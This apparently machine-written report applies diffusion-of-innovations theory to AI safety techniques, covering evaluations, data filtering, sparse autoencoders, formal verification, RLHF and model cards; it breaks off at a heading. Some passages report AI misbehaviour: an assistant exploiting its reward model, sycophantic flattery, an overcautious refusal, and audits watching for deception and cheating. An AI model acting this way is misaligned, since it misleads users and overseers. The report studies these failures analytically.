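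An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has said that removing only material directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect, and that removing enough to make a real difference would probably have made the models much less useful for science. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the experiments behind this judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether a better filter would have changed it.

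Filtering is also inflexible. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wanted one model with advanced virology knowledge and another without it would have to train both. Anthropic has experimented with storing hazardous knowledge in a removable part of a single model, but has not used this in its products. Classifiers are more flexible than filtering. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic could retrain the classifier that screens the model's biology requests so that it blocked fewer harmless ones.

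Filtering is also hard to try out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as potentially expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback. Developers can experiment on small models, as Anthropic did, but may doubt that the results will hold for large ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity.

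Some developers have nevertheless adopted pretraining data filtering. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biology, with filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Rathi and Radford say that most frontier developers do some basic filtering, but this can mean very different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of specific harms for future training data.

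Competitors have little chance to learn from one another's filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright.

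### Sparse autoencoders at two companies

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret, because each usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the list in terms of "features", which they hope will each match one concept. If **x** is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

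**f** = ReLU(*W***x** + **b**) and **x̂** = *V***f** + **c**,

where **f** holds the strengths of the features, **x̂** is an attempt to reconstruct **x**, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, **b** and **c** to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. There may be tens of thousands of features, but only a few dozen are active on a given word. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give the feature a name, such as "deception".

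Google DeepMind invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. They noted that the cost of training such a collection had limited research outside industry.

In 2025 some of the same researchers (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) tested whether the method could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks absent from the training data. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations using labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data, and one using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar tricks. Adapting the autoencoders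 to chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team decided to do less fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, citing its own disappointing results and several others. In one of the other studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the method's apparent successes with simpler techniques. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) has since added to the doubts. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

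Anthropic used the method again on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too capable for general release, and published the model's system card in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, researchers trained an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and found features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and monitored them using features for deception, cheating and distress. Anthropic used similar methods on its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that the audit was becoming routine.

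Relative advantage may best explain the difference between the companies, because they were using autoencoders for different jobs. Google DeepMind knew what it wanted to detect and had labelled examples, which a linear probe requires. An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour in a new model may not know which concepts to label. An autoencoder is more attractive in that case because it can reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Complexity and trialability can't explain the difference, since Google DeepMind had the skills and had already trained hundreds of autoencoders.

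Compatibility probably also helped, because Anthropic already carried out a long alignment assessment before release and could add the autoencoder's results to it.

The companies also disagree less than their decisions suggest. Smith and colleagues kept sparse autoencoders in their toolkit and thought they might help with audits and with investigating puzzling behaviour. They had already used them to find faults in their dataset. They cut back research on improving the method, whereas Anthropic's audits apply it. It remains uncertain whether Anthropic's autoencoders reveal much that methods needing fewer resources would miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says it is unclear whether current methods of this kind are good enough to catch the most important failures that behavioural tests miss.

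Sparse autoencoders have also been used for something other than audits, which Rogers would call re-invention. Rathi and Radford used them to label medical tokens for their filter, and this worked better than the supervised methods they compared it with.

### Designs with formal guarantees

Tests can show that a model behaved well on the cases somebody tried, while a formal guarantee would cover every case within stated limits. In a well-known 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers would write a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the AI's actions meet the specification, or at least bound the probability that they do.

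Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks. In 2017, a team at Stanford proved several properties of networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 internal units that could be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The team's software ruled out most of these without checking them one by one. Frontier models are many millions of times larger than these networks.

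Formal verification may have worse problems than the size of neural networks. Engineers can define a collision in terms of distance and speed, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "does not help anyone build a weapon". A proof would also apply only to the engineers' written model of the world. And as Barez and colleagues point out, people design a neural network's training procedure but do not specify what the network learns, so there is no readable design to check against a specification.

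Since no frontier model has such a guarantee, no one has measured its drawbacks or benefits at that scale. Developers could more easily adopt formal methods for parts of a system, such as the software that limits which files a model can open. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about the model itself.

### Scoring the four techniques

The ratings in this table are judgements. Each cell includes a fact that supports its rating, but a reader who weighed the facts differently could reasonably change many of the ratings.

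| Attribute | Capability evaluations | Pretraining data filtering | Sparse autoencoders | Formal guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | High: results led OpenAI to delay Astra and strengthen its safeguards | Mixed: resists retraining, but not hazardous text in the prompt (O'Brien and colleagues) | Mixed: lost to linear probes (Smith and colleagues), but used in Anthropic's audits | Low so far: proofs cover small networks, not frontier models |
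| Compatibility | High: leaves the model unchanged | Mixed: OpenAI reused existing filters, but Anthropic objects to one fixed set of capabilities | Fairly high: works on a trained model | Low: developers do not specify what a model learns (Barez and colleagues) |
| Complexity (lower is better) | Medium: exams are simple, but METR made 17 recommendations on one evaluation | Medium: a word list and a small classifier, but hard choices about what to remove | High: most designs missed over 90 per cent of known features (Korznikov and colleagues) | Very high: needs a mathematical definition of harm |
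| Trialability | High: a team can run one test on an existing model | Low: experiments are costly and slow (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*) | High: Lieberum and colleagues released ready-made autoencoders | Low for whole models, higher for small components |
| Observability | Medium: xAI reports its assessments, but Meta gives few details | Low: developers do not say precisely what they filter (O'Brien and colleagues) | Medium: Anthropic describes its findings in a system card | High in principle: others could check a published proof |

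Evaluations do well on most attributes and have spread further than formal guarantees, which do badly on most, as the theory predicts. The adoption of the two techniques in between is harder to explain. Sparse autoencoders are easier to try than data filtering, yet filtering seems to be more widely used, perhaps because developers were already cleaning their data for other reasons.

The table can't test the theory, because it covers too few techniques and the ratings were made after the outcome was known. Knowing that evaluations have spread makes it tempting to rate them highly.

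### When success is an event that does not happen

All four techniques are at least partly preventive innovations, which people adopt now to lower the chance of an unwanted event later. Rogers says in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002) that these spread rather slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. His examples in a book chapter, *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010), include low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance. An Iowa farmer who planted hybrid corn could look at his harvest a few months later, but a household that installs a burglar alarm and has no burglary can't tell whether the alarm made any difference.

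An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a developer. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the developer $1 billion and society as a whole $20 billion. A safety technique would halve the chance, to 0.5 per cent. Its expected value each year is

- for the developer, 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million
- for society, 0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million.

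If the technique costs $20 million a year, the developer loses $15 million a year on average by adopting it, while society gains $80 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will decline, even if it understands the risk perfectly. It would adopt the technique only if an accident would cost it at least $4 billion, or if it believed the yearly chance of an accident was at least 4 per cent.

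Experience would do little to correct a mistaken belief about the risk, because a developer is almost as likely to go ten years without an accident if it doesn't use the technique (90 per cent, or 0.99¹⁰) as if it does (95 per cent, or 0.995¹⁰). Managers who decided against the technique and had no accident would probably feel vindicated, and competitors watching them would see no reason to adopt it.

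This problem affects some techniques more than others. Evaluations immediately give a developer information about its own model, which may be useful even if no accident was coming. When OpenAI tested Astra, for example, it also found software flaws that it could report to the software's maintainers. Nobody can observe the attacks that a filter prevents, but the filter can lower a model's score on an exam about weapons within one training run. That lower score makes the benefit easier to see, provided that managers believe it means a lower risk.

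### Indifference, inconvenience and uncompetitiveness

Safety researchers have discussed three reasons why a developer might not use an existing technique. The developer may not care, because it is under very little pressure from its leaders, staff or anyone else. It may care somewhat but find the technique too inconvenient. Or the technique may make its model much worse or more expensive than competing models. In a simple version of this view, a developer adopts a technique when the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience.

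Inconvenience corresponds mainly to low compatibility and high complexity. Suppose a safer way of training required engineers to write all their code in an unfamiliar programming language. The resulting model might be just as good, but the company would have to abandon its existing tools and retrain its staff. Engineers who would rather automate everything could similarly resist a technique that needs constant work with human annotators. Low trialability adds to the inconvenience, since the company has to change its habits before it knows whether doing so is worthwhile.

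A safety technique is uncompetitive when it lacks relative advantage, usually because its alignment tax is high. For example, Anthropic objected to broad filtering because it feared losing much of what makes its models useful to scientists. Google DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders also concerned relative advantage, but the company was comparing them with another safety technique. Nothing in that decision suggests that autoencoders would have made its products worse.

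Indifference is harder to classify because it describes the adopter more than the technique, but it can look like low relative advantage. In the invented example, a developer that cared about society's losses as much as its own would value the technique at $100 million, while another developer values it at $5 million. Rogers's definitions allow for this difference because they concern what the adopter perceives. But a survey that recorded only "low relative advantage" would not show whether the engineers doubted the technique or the managers did not care about the harm.

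Better tools can reduce inconvenience, and further research may make an uncompetitive technique competitive, but neither will do much to sway an indifferent company. Seeing what developers do when a technique becomes easier to use could help distinguish between these explanations for not adopting it. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code in 2025. If developers that had cited cost or difficulty tried the code and still didn't filter for biological hazards, inconvenience would become a less convincing explanation. Outsiders can't currently make this comparison because developers disclose so little about their pretraining data.

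## Why did reinforcement learning from human feedback spread to nearly every developer?

RLHF spread mainly because it made models much more useful to customers, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. It came out of safety research, but a developer could adopt it for purely commercial reasons. The first three companies to publish language models trained with RLHF all employed people who had worked on the original research. Most others followed only after ChatGPT succeeded.

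Developers have since changed the technique a great deal. Nearly all of them now train models on judgements of the models' own answers, but those judgements often come from software instead of people.

### How RLHF works

RLHF is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to define or demonstrate it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model trained to continue text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

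Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine model-generated answers. Each ranking produced many comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

The engineers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*) to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. They assumed that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, and chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. If a person preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, the loss for that pair is

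−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

If the reward model scores two answers at 2 and 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first 73 per cent of the time, since σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor preferred the first answer and 1.31 if she preferred the second, and training changes the scores more when the loss is larger.

In the last stage, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average of

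*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)),

where π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its size. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward.

Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates because nothing like them appeared in the reward model's training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) warns that a model rewarded only for cheerful text would become incoherent.

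### From video games to chatbots

Researchers had trained software on human ratings before, but only on fairly simple tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the idea work with deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two and chose the better one in each pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

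Paul Christiano led the RLHF work at OpenAI. In his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He tried the method on a language model in 2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

Ziegler and colleagues succeeded two years later with GPT-2. They used 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue stories in a particular style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. OpenAI improved the method in its 2020 work on summaries, and part of the team then began applying it to products.

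*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. DeepMind then trained Sparrow to search for evidence and obey 23 written rules, as described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022).

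The most convenient records for later systems are Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the published training recipes that Lambert and Timbers (2026) organize in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*.

| Date | Developer | Use of RLHF | Link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Atari games and simulated robots | Older research on learning from ratings |
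| September 2019 | OpenAI | Style and summaries with GPT-2 | Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, from the 2017 paper |
| 2020 | OpenAI | Better summaries | The 2019 team, by then under Christiano |
| March 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT | Christiano and Jan Leike, from the 2017 paper |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | A helpful and harmless assistant | Amodei and Brown, from the 2017 and 2019 papers |
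| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow | Geoffrey Irving, from the 2019 paper |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | InstructGPT's methods |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2, with several rounds of RLHF and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | Published research |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | The last training stage of R1, alongside rewards for correct answers | Published research |

NVIDIA and Ai2, a non-profit institute that releases its training recipes, also adopted RLHF or closely related methods. Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba, have used recipes similar to DeepSeek's.

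The 2017 paper was public, but for five years the method spread mostly between companies that exchanged staff. Amodei and Brown had left OpenAI for Anthropic, Irving had left OpenAI for DeepMind, and Leike had left DeepMind for OpenAI. Other companies could have used the method but didn't. Google, for example, collected human ratings for its LaMDA chatbot, but according to Glaese and colleagues it used supervised training and ranking instead of reinforcement learning.

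People who move between developers may carry practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to write instructions for contractors or notice when training is going wrong. But the table can't show that the moves caused adoption. DeepMind helped write the 2017 paper, so it might have built something like Sparrow without Irving.

### A safety technique that customers wanted

RLHF's relative advantage was large and easy to measure. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors preferred answers from a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. On tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

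Some of this improvement came from the first stage, in which the model only imitates good answers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only through that stage. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 per cent of the time, so training on comparisons added considerably to the improvement.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback required little extra computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), about 1.6 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. That figure excludes the contractors' wages and the experiments before the final run, but Ouyang and colleagues say the total was still a fraction of what GPT-3 cost.

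RLHF also had an alignment tax, because the trained model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses, but did not eliminate them, by mixing some of the original pretraining into the last stage. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote, and they presented RLHF as a low-tax technique.

Anthropic's results were even more encouraging. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models much worse at standard language tests, but that models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. It also made models already trained on code better at programming. The researchers concluded there was little reason to release a model without RLHF.

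Unlike most preventive innovations, RLHF brought an immediate benefit, since customers preferred the answers of models trained with it. A developer therefore didn't need to worry about accidents to want it.

However, the advantage OpenAI measured was mostly in helpfulness. It told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and left for later work the question of when a model should refuse. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for harmlessness and found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did worse than chance at judging the other.

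RLHF was fairly compatible with existing practice because it starts from a finished pretrained model, so a company could add it without changing how it pretrained. OpenAI also had a ready supply of realistic prompts from people trying out its models. The main mismatch was the need to manage large amounts of human labour. Lambert, who has bought RLHF data, describes suppliers that put big customers first and book their workers weeks ahead. He adds that a team without working RLHF software may be unable to use the data when it arrives.

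### Trying it out and seeing it work

Researchers could try RLHF on a small scale from 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues released their code, some of their human comparisons and a few trained models. The code worked only with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons in 2022, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, still takes its prompts for the RLHF stage from Anthropic's collection.

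Free software made RLHF easier to try. TRL, a library from the open-source AI company Hugging Face, packages the training steps so that engineers don't have to write the algorithms themselves. A library like this is also a channel of diffusion, because it gives engineers debugged, working defaults even if they have never met anyone who has used RLHF. Nobody appears to have measured how many developers adopted the technique this way. Libraries probably mattered most to universities and small companies, since the first adopters had written their own code before most of these tools existed.

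Small trials of RLHF could also mislead. An Iowa farmer could plant an acre of hybrid corn and learn roughly what a whole field would yield. But a developer that tried RLHF on a small model in 2022 might have seen the severe performance losses that Anthropic reported, and concluded that they were too large to accept. Anthropic's researchers warned against this mistake. Companies that could afford to experiment on large models were more likely to discover that RLHF was worth using.

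ChatGPT then made the results visible to the public. In its announcement, which Lambert quotes, OpenAI said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT but with slight differences in data collection. Few safety techniques have been demonstrated so publicly. Still, outsiders could see only how the whole product behaved, and had to rely on OpenAI's account of which part of the training produced that behavior.

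According to Lambert, a popular view in 2023 was that imitating good answers was enough, and many companies doubted that they needed RLHF. Researchers had built inexpensive imitations of ChatGPT by training open models on a few tens of thousands of example conversations, and the results were impressive in casual use. Lambert thinks the companies that adopted RLHF early ended up ahead. He has spent much of his career on the technique, so he may be inclined to credit it, but Meta's investment in several rounds of RLHF for Llama 2 suggests that at least one large competitor agreed.

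### Removing the reward model

The standard recipe was complex because engineers had to train a reward model, generate new answers throughout the last stage of training, and keep an unstable algorithm under control. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to do without the separate reward model. The objective of the last stage has a known solution. For a given reward, the best possible model gives each answer the probability

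π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the model:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is

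−log σ(β log(π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)) − β log(π(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*))).

Engineers can train the language model directly on this loss, using stored comparisons. Compared with the original model, the trained model is more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. This simpler method, usually called DPO, matched or beat RLHF in the paper's experiments on summaries and short dialogues.

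Even so, DPO took months to catch on. The paper appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls no influential models trained with it until the autumn. Researchers found then that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step), and open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made it popular. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, so the simpler method appealed to large developers too.

These events partly fit the finding by Chauhan and colleagues that complexity barely predicts whether organisations adopt a technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all adopted RLHF while it was still difficult. Open-source groups found it harder because they had fewer engineers and could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. DPO reduced the engineering work, but these groups still needed comparisons to train on. Cheap AI-generated comparisons solved that problem, and Lambert credits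 one such dataset, UltraFeedback, with starting the spread of DPO.

### What exactly spread?

RLHF was already changing before most developers had adopted it. DeepMind's contractors, for instance, chose which of Sparrow's answers they liked best and also judged whether it had broken particular rules. When they tried to make the trained model break a rule, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations.

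In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced people's judgements about harmlessness with those of a language model that followed written principles, but still used human feedback to train the helpful model it started from. Other developers adopted AI feedback largely because of the price. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a model.

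Developers have also replaced the reward model with automatic checks wherever they can. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Ai2 named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in its 2024 Tülu 3 recipe, and DeepSeek made it the centre of R1's training a few months later. Preference judgements remain useful for tasks without a checkable answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes using both kinds of reward together.

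| System | Source of the judgements | How they changed the model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | People | Reinforcement learning against a reward model |
| *Constitutional AI*, 2022 | People for helpfulness, a language model for harmlessness | Reinforcement learning against a reward model |
| Llama 3, 2024 | People, and a reward model that selected good answers | Imitation of the selected answers, then DPO |
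| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Mostly automatic checks, with reward models for preferences at the end | Reinforcement learning |
| *Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026 | Automatic checks, and a reward model trained on selected pairs of answers | Reinforcement learning |
| *Rufus-Air*, 2026 | A public reward model, with no new human labels | Reinforcement learning |

Some recipes from 2026 add another step. The developer trains several specialist models, perhaps one for mathematics and another for programming, then trains a single general model to match them. The general model writes its own answers, and the developer measures how likely the relevant specialist would have been to choose each word. Lambert and Timbers trace this method to a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in January 2026. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists in April, but Microsoft combined its specialists differently in June, and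 other developers don't mention the method.

None of the systems after *Constitutional AI* in the table follows InstructGPT's recipe exactly. Llama 3 used human preferences without reinforcement learning against a reward model, while *Rufus-Air* used reinforcement learning against a reward model without human preferences and called it RLHF. Adoption would be nearly universal if RLHF meant any training on judgements of a model's answers, but it might have fallen since 2023 if the term required both human comparisons and reinforcement learning.

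It is hard to say how much human feedback remains, because the leading companies don't publish how they combine human and AI comparisons. Lambert reports that models now write most of the example answers for the imitation stage, because they do it better than most people. For comparisons, academic studies often find that AI works about as well as humans, but frontier developers still pay for human data and regard it as a competitive advantage. Lambert thinks human comparisons are noisier, but AI comparisons repeat the same biases throughout a dataset.

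### Would RLHF have spread anyway?

Christiano wrote his 2023 post partly to answer safety researchers who thought work on RLHF had done more harm than good. They argued that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well. He also thought other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

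One critic found this hard to understand so soon after ChatGPT's release. The critic considered RLHF more or less the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF pipeline, and the critic thought it should not count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also believed John Schulman, whose team he credited with ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. The critic doubted this because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

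The critic is partly right about the years before ChatGPT. Nearly all the early adopters had a connection to the people who wrote the 2017 paper, even though any company could have copied it. The critic overlooked Sparrow, but Irving was on that team, so it is weak evidence of independent adoption. However, Ziegler and colleagues mention that Böhm and colleagues were also training a summariser on human evaluations in 2019. If two groups had the idea at about the same time, a third would probably have had it soon after.

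The rapid adoption after ChatGPT fits both accounts. Christiano would say companies built RLHF once it became commercially valuable, and the critic would say they copied OpenAI. A company with a strong commercial reason to develop RLHF and no example to follow would settle the question, but there was none.

There is better evidence on whether imitation would have been good enough. Christiano pointed to direct comparisons of two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. He described the difference as real but modest. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved far worse than ChatGPT. But the claim that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF was a guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

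Another participant suggested that RLHF affects how often a model gives terrible answers more than it affects the model's good answers. That could reconcile the two examples, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries more about the chatbot's worst answers than its average ones.

Later experience suggests each side was partly right. Lambert says that attempts to replace RLHF with small amounts of imitation repeatedly fell short under more thorough testing. But Llama 3 did well without reinforcement learning against a reward model, so developers did find a simpler alternative to that step, though they have found it harder to give up comparisons between answers.

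### Did its success do harm?

The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano first rejected the figure, then said he could probably accept it once he realised that the critic was counting all AI investment, which the critic put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. They still disagreed about how far ChatGPT's release had brought forward powerful AI. Christiano thought one to four weeks, and the critic thought eight to sixteen. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four of those weeks.

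All these numbers were guesses, and they left out an effect of RLHF that became clear only later. Lambert says that training on checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models that followed, builds extensively on the software and ideas of RLHF. RLHF may therefore have sped up AI more than these guesses allowed for.

Christiano had hoped that RLHF would prepare the way for safer methods. People can reward only what they can judge, so he wanted to move on to techniques such as debate, in which AI systems help people evaluate difficult answers. He thought this work had to begin with a basic version that functioned. But he admitted in the exchange that debate had needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considered this the best argument that early work on RLHF had achieved little, since researchers could have waited for someone else to do it.

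Another objection was that RLHF hides problems. If people reward answers that look good, a model may learn to give answers that look good but are wrong, and its developer may stop searching for a deeper solution. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a mild version of this in 2019. Their summariser learned to copy whole sentences from the original article, perhaps because copying was an easy way to be accurate and some contractors used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The contractors preferred these summaries to human-written ones.

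Too much training against a reward model makes this worse. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one and used the other to check its progress. The two models' scores matched fairly well for the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the other, which suggests the assistant was exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against.

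Released models have had similar failures. An early version of Llama 2's chatbot refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer because it took the word literally. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter people so much that it encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Lambert blames refusals like Llama 2's more on the developers' choice of data than on RLHF itself. Flattery is harder to separate from RLHF because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

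In reply to the objection, Christiano said that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the underlying problems. He also argued that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce and examine, and that developers without it would have tried cruder ways to hide the same faults. The failures described here partly support him, since researchers and users noticed them, but they don't show how many faults RLHF has hidden from everyone.

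## How did model cards and system cards pass from academia into industry?

Model cards came mostly from industry, so nobody had to bring them there from a university. Eight of the nine people who proposed them worked at Google, and the ninth was at the University of Toronto. They presented the idea at an academic conference in January 2019, and other companies could read about it in the published paper.

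A model card is a short structured document on a model's intended use, performance and limits. By 2025 about two thirds of the models on Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing AI models, had one, but many of those cards left out information that the inventors of model cards wanted included. Leading developers now usually publish system cards, which are much longer reports on a deployed system, its risk tests and its safeguards. These developers publish far more than the inventors asked for on some subjects and less on others.

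### The 2019 proposal

Developers used to release models with little documentation, and faults often became known only after they had harmed people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition software could not detect her face. She and her collaborators then showed that such systems made errors disproportionately often on darker-skinned women. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers look for such failures and publish the results when they release a model.

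"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a card of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people or types of camera that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

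The most demanding request in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was for test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, the paper described a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women, because the company had hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

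Test results can hide the same problem. Suppose a face detector misses 2 per cent of lighter-skinned men, 4 per cent of darker-skinned men, 4 per cent of lighter-skinned women and 30 per cent of darker-skinned women. If the test includes equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is 10 per cent. The rate is 17 per cent both for women and for darker-skinned people. The 30 per cent rate appears only when the results are broken down by gender and skin tone together.

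Mitchell and colleagues let developers adapt the model card's sections to their model and did not require them to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also noted in the template that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". This flexibility made model cards compatible with the way companies already worked, but it also let developers leave out a great deal and still call the result a model card.

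### How the card reached other developers

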